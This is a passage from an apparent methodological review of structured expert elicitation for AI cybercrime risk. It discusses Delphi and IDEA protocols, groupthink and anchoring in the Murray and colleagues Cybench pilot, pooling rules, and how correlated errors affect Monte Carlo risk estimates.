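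Most organisers shorten the process by writing the questions themselves and stopping after two or three rounds. Rowe and Wright think three rounds of estimates are generally enough, but the evidence is thin. In one study accuracy improved until the fourth round, and in another it improved until the third and then fell. Panellists also tend to drop out after each round. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds to force agreement if experts have good grounds for their different answers.

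The IDEA protocol has two rounds of estimates with one discussion between them. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by the protocol's developers, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. The experts first investigate the question, clarify its meaning with the organisers, and privately give a range and a best guess. The facilitator then shows them how their answers compare and has them question each other's evidence, in a workshop or by phone or email. Finally, they make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these by arithmetic. The discussion is meant to remove ambiguity, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, and the experts don't have to agree.

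When estimates are anonymous, a junior analyst can disagree with a famous one without worrying about rank, and the famous one can change an answer without losing face. Written reasons let people judge an argument on its merits rather than by how many people support it, and they expose misreadings that a number alone would hide. The facilitator has to make sure that everyone hears quiet members' views and that the discussion deals with real disagreements. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the IDEA protocol to score emerging issues and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure wouldn't distort them.

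Anonymity doesn't remove all of the pressure to conform. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people saw only a summary of others' answers before revising their own, yet they still influenced each other substantially, even on questions of pure logic. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer the question confidently but wrongly. If most of a panel starts out confident and wrong, showing everyone the majority view will probably make the panel less accurate.

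The facilitator can also steer the panel without meaning to. In the method that Murray and colleagues used for ransomware, the organisers direct the discussion to trends and disagreements in the first estimates, and send everyone a summary before the second estimate. An expert who is unsure may rely heavily on that summary. *Delphi Critique*, an early attack on the Delphi method, criticised it for "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Organisers can reduce this risk by circulating the experts' reasons in full and having someone with no stake in the result write the summary.

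### Closer together or closer to the truth?

Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found 12 studies in which Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of answers people gave alone, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original method.

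The 12-to-2 tally is less decisive than it sounds, because only five of the 12 studies reported a significant gain in accuracy, and two of those five may describe the same data. The other seven gave qualified support. In one of them, panels became more accurate over the rounds about when an event would happen but not about whether it would happen, and most questions about AI catastrophes are of the second kind. In another, staff from a computing company and the navy improved on questions from their own field and got worse on questions outside it. This is a problem for panels on AI and cybercrime, because most members are outside their field for part of the question.

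An improvement between the first and last rounds doesn't show that the feedback caused it, since people may do better when they think again. When researchers had control groups answer repeatedly without feedback, they found that feedback was unnecessary or even harmful. Rowe and Wright attributed this to the kind of feedback, which was generally a mean or median without reasons. In their own experiment, some people received no feedback, some received averages, and some received other people's reasons without the averages. Those who received reasons improved the most. They were less inclined to change their answers than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The others made bigger changes that were no more likely to be improvements.

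Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of answering a second time. They asked students 16 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest building, and paid them for accuracy. One set of 92 students answered every question twice, alone. Two other sets of about the same size first answered alone, in groups of eight to ten. They then saw a table of their group's answers and confidence ratings, typed messages to each other for 90 seconds and answered again. The students who worked alone didn't improve significantly on any question, while those who had a discussion improved on 12 of the 16. Discussion also narrowed the spread of answers on more than 80% of the questions.

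This contradicted a 2011 experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (a different Lorenz from the one who tested panels of language models). Their participants saw other people's estimates over five rounds and did no better than people without feedback. Gürçay and colleagues suggest that seeing estimates without reasons may not have been enough to improve accuracy, which would fit Rowe and Wright's result.

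These comparisons measure each student's own error, but an organiser needs to know the panel's error. Suppose the true value is 20 and five people answer 5, 15, 25, 30 and 50. The median answer is 25, and the typical person is wrong by 10. If everyone then moves halfway towards the median, the answers become 15, 20, 25, 27.5 and 37.5. The typical person is now wrong by only 5, but the panel's median is still 25. Gürçay and colleagues model discussion in much the same way, with people moving from their own answers towards the group's median and confident people moving less. In such a model, the panel's estimate improves mainly if the confident people are also the accurate ones.

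A larger group doesn't seem to solve the problem. In their forecasting experiment, Bolger and colleagues found that group size affected how likely people were to change their opinions, but not how much their opinions improved.

The IDEA protocol has had a more realistic test. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that the protocol improved the judgements of 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, who forecast 14 events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef that the researchers could later check. Discussion probably helps when people exchange reasons and know different things, but the evidence that it brings answers closer together is much stronger than the evidence that it makes the panel's combined answer more accurate.

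### The Cybench pilot

The pilot that Murray and colleagues ran for their work on AI and cybercrime shows how discussion can affect a panel within two hours. In the scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large American company through carefully targeted fake emails. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would then succeed in creating and deploying its malware. The organisers gave them a 25% baseline, which came from professional forecasters in another study.

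The experts answered the same question five times, each time assuming that a different Cybench task was the hardest one the criminals' AI system could solve. The organisers ordered the tasks by how long the fastest human team had needed, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. Each task was scheduled for 15 minutes. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about the task, enter an estimate in an online spreadsheet and give a short reason, then five minutes to look at their colleagues' estimates and discuss them, and two and a half minutes to revise. They worked in two groups that never discussed the tasks with each other.

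The panel estimated 30% to 35% for the AI systems of the time, an increase of 5 to 10 percentage points, and 40% to 65% for a system that could solve the whole benchmark. The benchmark has four tasks that took people longer than the hardest one the experts saw, so the second estimate involves a small extrapolation.

The table below averages the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published. It shows each group's average before and after discussion.

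| Hardest task the AI system can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% | 58% |

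The two groups read the same descriptions and started close together, but they ended 34 points apart. Group A came to stress how much a capable system would help criminals with limited skills, while Group B focused more on the arguments that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about real malware development and that few people know how to use a language model effectively.

The overall average of 58% for the hardest task therefore did not reflect any panel member's view. With only one group, the organisers would have reported about 72% or 38%, and the members' agreement would have made either figure look reliable. Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's estimates as a conservative lower bound, partly because its members agreed more closely. This seems too generous, since Group B had only two members on the last three tasks.

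Seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question, but the organisers excluded two of them for misreading the questions. The estimates for the three hardest tasks, which produced the most striking results, therefore come from five people. The estimates for the first two tasks also include two experts who stopped answering after those tasks.

### Correction or conformity?

Murray and colleagues published both rounds of answers, so readers can check who moved and in which direction. The seven experts gave 29 pairs of first- and second-round answers and changed their minds in 19 of them, typically by about two points. In 17 of those 19 cases, the expert moved towards the median of the other group members' first answers. We would expect this whether the experts learned from each other or gave in to each other.

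The largest change was on the first task, where expert 6 went from 75% to 30% after the other two members of the group had said 25% and 25.5%. Expert 6 was probably correcting a mistake. Murray and colleagues mention that some experts interpreted the early questions differently, and expert 6 may have given the chance of failure, which is 75% if the chance of success is 25%. On the next task, before seeing anyone else's answer, expert 6 began with 25.1%, the lowest figure on the panel. If expert 6 had still believed in 75% and had lowered it only out of politeness, this estimate would probably have been higher.

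This one change also explains most of the fall in the panel's average on that task, from 35% to 28%. The median was 28% in both rounds.

Expert 3's change on the fourth task is harder to judge. This expert first said 40%, then moved to 55% after seeing that two colleagues had said 55% and 60%. The written reason for the 40% was that solving the task showed an ability to reason about layers of security that also exist in other systems, but this could also support 55%. Expert 3 started at 70% on the fifth task, so the higher view had lasted, but that doesn't show whether a good argument or the two colleagues' confidence had produced it.

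Only expert 5 wrote down how the discussion had changed their thinking. On the last task, they explained that it had persuaded them to ask whether a task resembled a real network rather than whether it was hard. Expert 5 seems to have changed their mind for a reason, but that reason was Group B's shared argument, and they had not heard Group A's reply to it. An expert who hears only one group's discussion can respond sensibly to every argument in it and still end up with a one-sided view.

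Group B shows the clearest warning sign of groupthink. Its two remaining members gave identical final answers on each of the last three tasks (30%, 33% and 38%). They had started within three percentage points of each other each time, so neither had to move far. Still, the second person's answers add very little information to the first's.

The groups also split early. On the second task, all four members of Group A started higher than all three members of Group B, before discussing that task. If the organisers had assigned the seven people to groups at random and the groups had not influenced anyone, the three lowest answers would all have landed in the group of three only one time in 35. The first discussion may have set each group's direction, or like-minded people may have ended up together, although the organisers had put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Giving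 the members a practice question before splitting them up would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

Some participants also reported feeling pressure to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of increasing difficulty. Some increase is reasonable, since a more capable system should give criminals at least as much help as a less capable one. But a person who adds a few points each time out of habit will produce a smooth rise whatever the tasks are. Organisers could give each expert the tasks in a different random order and check whether the estimates still rise with difficulty.

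### Why more discussion would not have settled it

The groups disagreed about what a test result implies about a real attack. Experts in the pilot had to infer general technical skill from one solved puzzle, and then infer from that skill an ability to help criminals succeed against a defended company. Groups A and B argued mostly about the second inference.

The first step was also doubtful. Experts pointed out that a task may take people a long time because it is tedious or needs a small piece of specialised knowledge, so solving it would not show that an AI system is generally skilled. They also asked whether the system could solve the task once or every time, how strong the company's defences were, how good the criminals were at using AI and how long they had. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with slightly different assumptions. A more precise question would remove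 this confusion, and the later ransomware study defined what counts as the hardest task a system can solve.

Even a precise question would leave the real disagreement unresolved. Discussion helps when some people have information that others lack, but nobody in either group had data on how much a puzzle-solving system helps real criminals. Rowe and Wright make a similar point about an experiment in which Delphi produced no gain because all the panellists had the same information. In such cases, a longer discussion can bring people closer to agreement without teaching them anything new.

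Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzle benchmarks won't help. They recommend tests that more closely resemble the real activity, especially uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without AI. They also recommend combining several tests with independent weaknesses, and studying why experts disagree about whether a test is valid. Studying the disagreement takes little effort. An organiser could ask experts on each side what result would change their minds, then run the test that both sides said would matter.

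### Errors that the whole panel shares

When experts share a bias, averaging their answers does not remove it, and Bolger and colleagues point out that the apparent consensus may make people more confident in the biased answer. The size of the problem depends on the correlation *r* between the experts' errors, which is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same error.

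Suppose each of *n* experts has an error of typical size σ, and any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average, which is the square of its typical error, is

σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* independent experts it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The table compares the ransomware study's nine experts with a panel of 272, the size of the largest AI Delphi mentioned so far.

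| Correlation between errors | 9 experts are worth | 272 experts are worth | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 272 | none |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between experts, recruiting another 263 people adds the equivalent of a fifth of an independent expert. However large the panel, it is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent experts, where *r* is the correlation between panel members.

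Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors are correlated when they estimate AI risk. The correlation is probably well above zero, since experts read the same reports and use the same AI systems, and both the specialists and the superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress. Experiments on panel size are consistent with this. According to Rowe and Wright, researchers who compared Delphi panels of five, seven, nine and 11 people found no clear differences in accuracy. If the correlation were 0.3, going from five people to 11 would reduce the typical error by only 9%, which a small experiment could easily miss.

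Discussion can make each expert more accurate but the panel's average less accurate, because it can increase the correlation between their errors. Suppose nine experts have independent errors of about 12 percentage points, so their average is typically wrong by 4 points. Discussion then cuts each expert's error to 9 points but raises the correlation to 0.5, and their average is now typically wrong by 6.7 points. If discussion had instead cut individual errors to 5 points, with the same correlation, the average would have been slightly more accurate than before, with a typical error of 3.7 points.

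Organisers can't detect shared errors from how much the panel disagrees. If nine experts have errors of about 12 points with a correlation of 0.5, an organiser who treats them as independent will calculate, from the spread of their estimates, a typical error of about 3 points for their average, when the real figure is about 9. To reduce the correlation, organisers can recruit people who rely on different evidence and keep groups apart until each has given its estimates. They can also allow for an error common to the whole panel when they state the final uncertainty.

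### Anchoring on a number the organisers supply

Organisers can introduce a shared error by giving experts a baseline. People tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts may anchor even on irrelevant quantities in the background material. They recommend supplying that material only after the first round, so that experts begin with their own reasoning and sources. Under the IDEA protocol, experts also give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, so that they don't anchor on it.

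In the pilot, the experts knew from the start that the baseline was 25%. None of their 58 estimates was below it, and on the first task all seven final answers were between 25.5% and 30%. Answers such as 25.1% and 25.5% suggest that the experts were taking the baseline and adding a little. The organisers partly wanted this, since the question was about the effect of AI on a group with a given chance of success. But the baseline was a judgement by forecasters, so any mistake in it carried over to every answer.

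It also matters how experts would have adjusted a different baseline. The panel raised the 25% baseline to between 30% and 35% to account for the AI systems of the time. The experts could have meant that AI adds 5 to 10 percentage points, or that it multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 to 1.4. If the true baseline were 10%, the first reading would give 15% to 20% and the second 12% to 14%. Organisers can't tell which one the experts meant unless they ask.

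In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues gave experts the risk model, past rates and incident reports before their first estimate, the opposite of what Hemming and colleagues advise. But a specialist who has never seen the statistics may make a first estimate that is wildly wrong, and experts who start from good data should do better. A compromise would be to ask each expert for a baseline, then show them the data, and then ask about AI. This would add one question per factor and show how far each expert had moved towards the organisers' figure.

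Murray and colleagues tested whether a cybersecurity expert reviewing the 12 baseline probabilities in one of their attack scenarios would accept wrong numbers. They replaced three of the probabilities with false figures and rewrote the explanations to match.

| Step of the attack | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% (20% to 90%) | 85% (60% to 95%) | Probably a little high, and suggested 60% |
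| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25% to 90%) | 90% (50% to 98%) | Also a little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% (75% to 95%) | 25% (10% to 40%) | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three planted figures, each time in the direction of the original, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. This is encouraging, but the test had only one subject, whom they had warned that some values might be false. Without that warning, a reviewer who trusted the organisers might not have mentioned a figure that seemed only a little high. For running malicious code, the reviewer suggested 60%, which was between the original and planted figures, a result that partial anchoring would also produce.

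The published record includes the reviewer's comments on the three planted estimates but not on the nine genuine ones, and the result means little without those. If the reviewer objected to only three of the 12 figures, the chance of picking exactly the planted ones by luck is one in 220. If the reviewer objected to eight, the chance of including all three planted ones by luck is about one in four. A stronger test would use several reviewers, give no specific warning, and include some errors small enough to be believable. Another useful test would be to plant a false baseline in a panel's background material, with the experts' prior consent to some deception, and see whether they catch it or repeat it in discussion.

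### Signs an auditor can look for

An auditor checking an elicitation for groupthink needs both rounds of answers, labelled by group and by anonymous expert, with the reasons for every change. The pilot provides most of this, but it has no separate column for the reasons behind second answers. It also asked for single probabilities instead of ranges, so nobody can check whether discussion made its experts' ranges too narrow. Each of the signs below also has an explanation other than groupthink, so the auditor should check whether that explanation fits.

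| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The spread shrinks sharply but nobody cites new evidence | Spread in each round, and reasons for changes | The discussion cleared up a misreading |
| Experts keep moving towards the same person | Each change, compared with colleagues' first answers | That person had relevant experience and described it |
| Each group agrees internally but the groups differ | Final answers by group | Like-minded people were together from the start |
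| Members give identical answers to question after question | Final answers within a group | They started from the same good data |
| Ranges get narrower after a discussion without new facts | Width of each expert's range in both rounds | Experts had been unsure what the question meant |
| Estimates stay just above the supplied baseline | Estimates and baseline side by side | AI adds little at that step |
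| The people who disagreed are missing from the last round | First answers of those who left or whose answers the organisers removed | They left for unrelated reasons |

Organisers can get better evidence of how discussion affects answers by keeping some experts out of it. With 12 experts, two groups of four could hold separate discussions while the other four answer twice on their own, as the control group did in Gürçay and colleagues' experiment. One question would show little with so few people, but over 50 questions the organisers could see whether the two discussion groups moved in the same direction or drifted apart, as the pilot's groups did. If they drifted apart while the answers of the four working alone stayed the same, the discussion probably moved the answers more than the evidence did.

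## Combining the experts and carrying their uncertainty through a risk model

Experts usually still disagree after the second round. To get one figure for the whole risk, the organisers have to pool the experts' distributions for each quantity and then multiply the quantities together. Both steps involve choices that can change the result more than tenfold, even with the same expert answers.

### Four ways to pool two experts

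Suppose two experts estimate the share of ransomware attempts that succeed. One is 90% sure it lies between 25% and 35%, and the other is 90% sure it lies between 60% and 80%. Assume both beliefs follow bell curves, with peaks at 30% and 70%.

The organisers could average the experts' percentiles. The two lower ends average 42.5% and the two upper ends 57.5%, giving a pooled range that neither expert believes. Alternatively, they could average the probabilities that the two experts gave to each possible value. The pooled curve then has one hump around 30% and another around 70%, with only about 1% of its probability between 42.5% and 57.5%.

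The geometric mean multiplies the heights of the two curves at each value, takes the square root, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The resulting curve has a single peak at 38%, closer to the first expert's peak because that expert gave the narrower range. The rule therefore gives more influence to a more confident expert, whether or not that confidence is justified. Performance weighting, as in Cooke's classical model, averages the probabilities but gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. The table assumes that the first expert gets 90% of the weight.

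| Pooling rule | Pooled 90% range | Chance that more than 60% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Average the percentiles | 42.5% to 57.5% | 1% |
| Average the probabilities | 26% to 78% | 48% |
| Geometric mean | 32% to 44% | practically none |
| Performance weights of 90% and 10% | 25% to 70% | 10% |

A developer worried about success rates above 60% would see a nearly even chance of them under one rule and almost no chance under two of the others.

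The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. Averaging percentiles makes sense if they agree about how attacks work and their answers differ only through small errors, which partly cancel. Ranges of 25% to 35% and 27% to 39% would average to 26% to 37%, and probably neither expert would object. Averaging percentiles makes less sense if the experts have different theories, as the two groups in the Cybench pilot did about what solving puzzles shows. Combining their 72% and 38% into 55% would hide that disagreement, while averaging the probabilities they assign to each possible value would keep both views in the result.

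Averaging probabilities has a weakness too. In the example, it gives the middle values almost no probability because both experts' ranges are narrow, although the truth could well be there if an AI system's puzzle skills carry over only partly to real attacks. Since most experts' ranges are too narrow, organisers would do better to widen them before pooling than to choose a rule that puts the answer in the middle. They also shouldn't summarise a two-humped curve with a single number. Here the mean is 50% and the median about 43%, and neither expert expects the truth to be near either figure.

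The average can also be too cautious. Suppose two analysts each start by giving a suspicious file a 50% chance of being malware. Each runs an independent test, and each arrives at 80%. Someone who knew both results would be about 94% sure, because each test multiplies the odds by four, giving odds of 16 to 1. The average of the two answers is only 80%. But multiplying the odds is right only if the analysts' evidence is separate, and experts on AI and crime have mostly read the same reports.

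For very small probabilities, the choice between an ordinary and a geometric mean can matter a lot. If one person says 1% and another says one in a million, the ordinary mean is 0.5% and the geometric mean is 0.01%. The ordinary mean depends almost entirely on the higher answer. The geometric mean is fifty times lower, even if the second person just typed a few zeros too many, and a single answer of zero makes it zero regardless of the other answers. The two means differ less when the answers are closer. The 2022 tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI, 0.4% and 3%, have an ordinary mean of 1.7% and a geometric mean of 1.1%.

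Murray and colleagues summarise the first round for the panel with the median, which limits the influence of outliers. They pool the final answers by averaging the experts' probabilities with equal weights. Without scores on seed questions, they had no good basis for unequal weights.

### One ransomware scenario, ten factors

Murray and colleagues built nine attack scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit that steals weapons designs. The researchers chose realistic, historically common combinations in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so an average over the nine would probably overstate the effect of AI on cybercrime as a whole.

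Nine of the 43 human experts invited worked on one scenario, and language models took their place for the other eight. In the human experts' scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with about $1 million in resources rents ransomware from a larger operator. The group attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. It gets in through a flaw in a web application, steals data, encrypts the firm's systems and hopes for a ransom of around $100,000.

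To split the chance of success into steps, the organisers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. They dropped staying in the network after a restart as inessential, since many ransomware groups now finish within a day. They also didn't ask about the effect of AI on any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time, such as collecting the data once inside. Six steps remained. Together with the number of groups, the number of attempts, and two kinds of damage (the ransom and the cost of recovery), they made ten factors. Each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates.

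The table gives the organisers' baselines for eight of the factors, with the arguments that the experts exchanged in the workshop.

| Factor | Baseline and 90% range | Why AI might help a lot | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making such attacks | 10 (1 to 40) | Newcomers could start from old ransomware code that anyone can get | The main barrier is getting an operator to accept you |
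| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | AI could automate the slowest technical work | More attacks attract more attention |
| Getting in | 60% (25% to 90%) | The harder test tasks involve flaws that let an attacker in | The easier tasks show little of use |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20% to 90%) | Weaker groups would catch up | Established groups already have the skill |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25% to 90%) | Most small firms have badly configured defences | Success depends mostly on the defender's set-up |
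| Moving to other machines | 65% (50% to 80%) | AI could do hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% (60% to 90%) | A system that got this far would seldom fail | Backups and good detection can still stop it |
| Getting paid | 30% (15% to 50%) | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasively | Company policy and professional negotiators matter more |

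The experts disagreed especially strongly about whether attackers would be paid, because many found it hard to infer anything about a ransom negotiation from a test of hacking skill. On the size of the ransom, some argued that gangs already demand as much as a firm can afford, while others thought attackers might use AI to find crueller threats, such as harming a hospital's patients.

Some baselines are rougher than the table suggests. The organisers had three estimates of how many attacks a group attempts in a year. Its members have time for about 150, historical records suggest 350, and a guess at how often a gang needs a success to stay motivated gives 400. They settled on 200. The 350 was calculated by dividing the roughly 35 successful attacks a year recorded for a ten-person group by an assumed success rate of 10%. But multiplying the most likely values for the steps up to and including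 encryption, including the easy ones, gives a success rate of only about 6%. At that rate, 35 successes would take nearly 550 attempts.

### Two benchmarks as indicators

Each factor depends on one of two benchmarks. The organisers mostly used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools, and BountyBench for factors that involve breaking into systems in everyday use. In BountyBench, the AI system has to detect, exploit or repair real software flaws from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report them. These tasks have no agreed order of difficulty, so the organisers had a language model rank them in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

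Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive or persuade people, although the experts had to use one of them to estimate payment and ransom. Several tests for each factor would be better, but with just two benchmarks of five levels each, an expert would already face 25 combinations per factor and 250 estimates in all.

Using the experts' answers requires placing a real AI system on the five-step scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest systems when the organisers ran their simulations in October 2025, had solved about half of Cybench. That corresponded to a task that took the fastest human team 45 minutes. The hardest task below that level in the experts' set had taken people 11 minutes, so the risk model used the experts' answers for a noticeably weaker system.

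On BountyBench the error may be in the opposite direction. The best system had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113 and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the organisers treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. They then used the experts' answers for a task they describe as number 13. In their own list of the experts' tasks, it is number 16. If that is right, the rule would have selected task 3, which is much easier.

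### From answers to curves

Before running a simulation, modelers have to turn the experts' ranges and best guesses into probability distributions it can draw values from. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution, which can skew in either direction and stays between 0 and 1, so the simulation can never draw a success rate of 110%.

Numbers of groups, attempts and dollars have no such ceiling. For these they use the PERT distribution, a beta curve stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with its peak at *m*. Its mean is

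(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

The expert's best guess serves as *m*, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the value they find most likely. A computer then searches for the *a* and *b* that put the right amount of probability inside the expert's range.

The baseline for attempts has a best guess, or most likely value, of 200 and a 90% range of 75 to 500. A PERT curve that fits these figures runs from about 20 to about 750, and its mean is (20 + 800 + 750) / 6, or about 260. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends further upwards than downwards. The number of groups is skewed the same way, with a best guess of 10 and a mean of about 18. Multiplying the two best guesses gives 2,000 attempts a year, but multiplying the means gives more than 4,000. Using only the experts' best guesses would therefore underestimate the expected damage, even if each guess were sound.

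### Drawing all the factors from one expert

The Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one of the nine experts at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. The losses from all the runs form the panel's distribution for the total risk.

Drawing every factor from one expert at a time preserves the link between their answers, since people who worry about one factor often worry about the others. Pooling the experts factor by factor and multiplying the pooled curves would be simpler, but it would combine one person's view of attackers with another's view of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert thinks 10% of attempts succeed and each success costs $50,000, while another says 40% and $500,000. Their expected losses per attempt are $5,000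 and $200,000, which average $102,500. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, it would also produce the mixed combinations, $50,000 and $20,000, and the average would fall to about $69,000.

Once the simulation has picked an expert, it draws that expert's factors independently, so it loses any connection between the expert's errors. An expert who is unsure whether benchmark scores mean anything for real attacks will probably estimate every factor too high or every factor too low. Murray and colleagues argue that all the estimates depend on the benchmarks, and that this explains part of the connection between steps. This dependence accounts for differences in how capable the AI system is, but not for doubt about what a given score implies. That doubt is the inference gap, arguably the largest source of uncertainty in the exercise. Murray and colleagues mention mathematical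 tools for linking the factors, including a shared cause that feeds into several of them, but left these tools out of the cyber models for simplicity.

Each expert estimates the chance of a step on the assumption that the previous step has succeeded. Without that assumption, multiplying the chances can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all firms have weak defences, which an attacker gets past 90% of the time at each of two steps, and the other half have strong defences, which an attacker gets past 10% of the time. Across all firms, each step succeeds 50% of the time, and multiplying the two figures gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The correct answer is 41%, because the firms where the first step worked are mostly weak ones, where the second usually works too. The wording of the question avoids this mistake if the experts picture a firm that attackers have already entered, not an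 average firm.

### What multiplication does to the uncertainty

The importance of the connections is easiest to see with lognormal quantities, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. Such a quantity is as likely to be more than three times its median as less than a third of it. Suppose four such factors each have a 90% range from a third of the median to three times the median.

Suppose a risk model multiplies four factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way. If their errors are independent, some cancel. The variances of the logarithms add up, so the typical error of the logarithm is only twice that of a single factor, and the total is uncertain by a factor of 3² = 9 either way. Multiplying the four lower ends together, and then the four upper ends, gives a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 instead, which is correct only if the factors are perfectly correlated, so that when one is too high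 they all are.

For factors with the same spread and a correlation of *r* between the logarithms of any two, the total is uncertain by a factor of

3^√(4 + 12*r*)

The correlation has an even stronger effect on the mean. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(*v*/2), where *v* is the variance of its logarithm. The logarithm of each factor has a variance of 0.446, so *v* is 1.78 if the factors are independent and 7.14 if they are perfectly correlated.

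| Correlation between factors | Total uncertain by a factor of | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 81 | 35 |

With a median loss of $10 million a year, the expected loss would be $24 million if the factors were independent and about $350 million if they were perfectly correlated. The experts' answers to each question would be the same in both cases. With perfect correlation, the true figure would have a 91% chance of being below the expected loss, because a small probability of enormous losses accounts for most of the expected loss.

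Errors in the estimates of AI's effect are probably positively correlated, since misjudging the system would distort attempts, success and damage alike. In the baseline, at least the errors in attempts and success rate should be negatively correlated. The organisers estimated past attempts by dividing known successes by an assumed success rate, so if the true rate is lower, the number of attempts must be higher. These errors cancel when the two quantities are multiplied, so a simulation that draws them independently overstates the baseline's uncertainty.

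Organisers could estimate the correlations by asking each expert a few extra questions, such as "If AI turned out to double the chance of an attacker getting in, which is more than you expected, how would you change your estimate of the number of attempts?" Ten factors form 45 pairs, which is too many to ask about, but five or six questions about the most uncertain factors would replace the assumption of independence where it matters most.

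### What the nine experts' answers showed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups and the damage, than about probabilities. As the test tasks became harder, their disagreement grew for quantities but stayed much the same for probabilities. Murray and colleagues think this partly reflects real uncertainty about what a very capable system would mean, but note that probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart the answers can be.

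The ceiling applies to each step, not to the whole attack. If AI raised all six steps in the table to 100%, the chance that an attempt ends with a payment would be about 30 times as large. Small differences of opinion about each step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the overall chance. Organisers who want to reduce the uncertainty shouldn't look only at the quantities.

Estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because the BountyBench tasks are more relevant to real attacks, or because the five that the organisers chose cover a wider range of difficulty.

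The pooled total is also heavily skewed towards large losses, with at least three-quarters of the simulated values below the mean. For a lognormal total, this happens when the 90% range extends further than a factor of about nine either side of the median. After adjusting for the overall spread, Murray and colleagues found that the tail of extreme values got heavier at higher AI capability. One would hope to see this, because experts should be less sure about an AI system that can solve every task in both benchmarks, which nobody has yet observed.

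A heavy tail in a pool of nine experts can come from one person, though. Suppose eight experts expect losses of $10 million a year and one expects $200 million. The pooled mean is about $31 million, but it drops to $10 million without that expert. Each expert supplies about 11% of the simulation runs, so one worried expert can also determine the upper end of the panel's 90% range. Organisers can check for this by repeating the simulation nine times, leaving out a different expert each time, and can publish how much the mean and the upper end change.

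Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. This is 1 if the expert's widest ranges always go with the answers furthest from the group, and about 0 if there is no connection. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Murray and colleagues reason that somebody who knows the answer should be confident and close to the consensus, while an outlier should be less sure. On this view, the expert with 0.08 took little account of the chance that the others were right.

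This measures attitude rather than accuracy, as they acknowledge, since the whole panel could be far from the truth. It also penalises an expert who knows something the others don't. The calculation doesn't adjust the width of each range for the expert's confidence level, which could be anything from 50% to 100%, so a narrow range may come from someone who was only 60% sure of it. Answers in dollars also have both wide ranges and large distances from the mean, simply because the numbers are large. If the calculation covers all ten factors together, this alone would push the correlation up, which would make a value of 0.08 more surprising and one of 0.8 less impressive.

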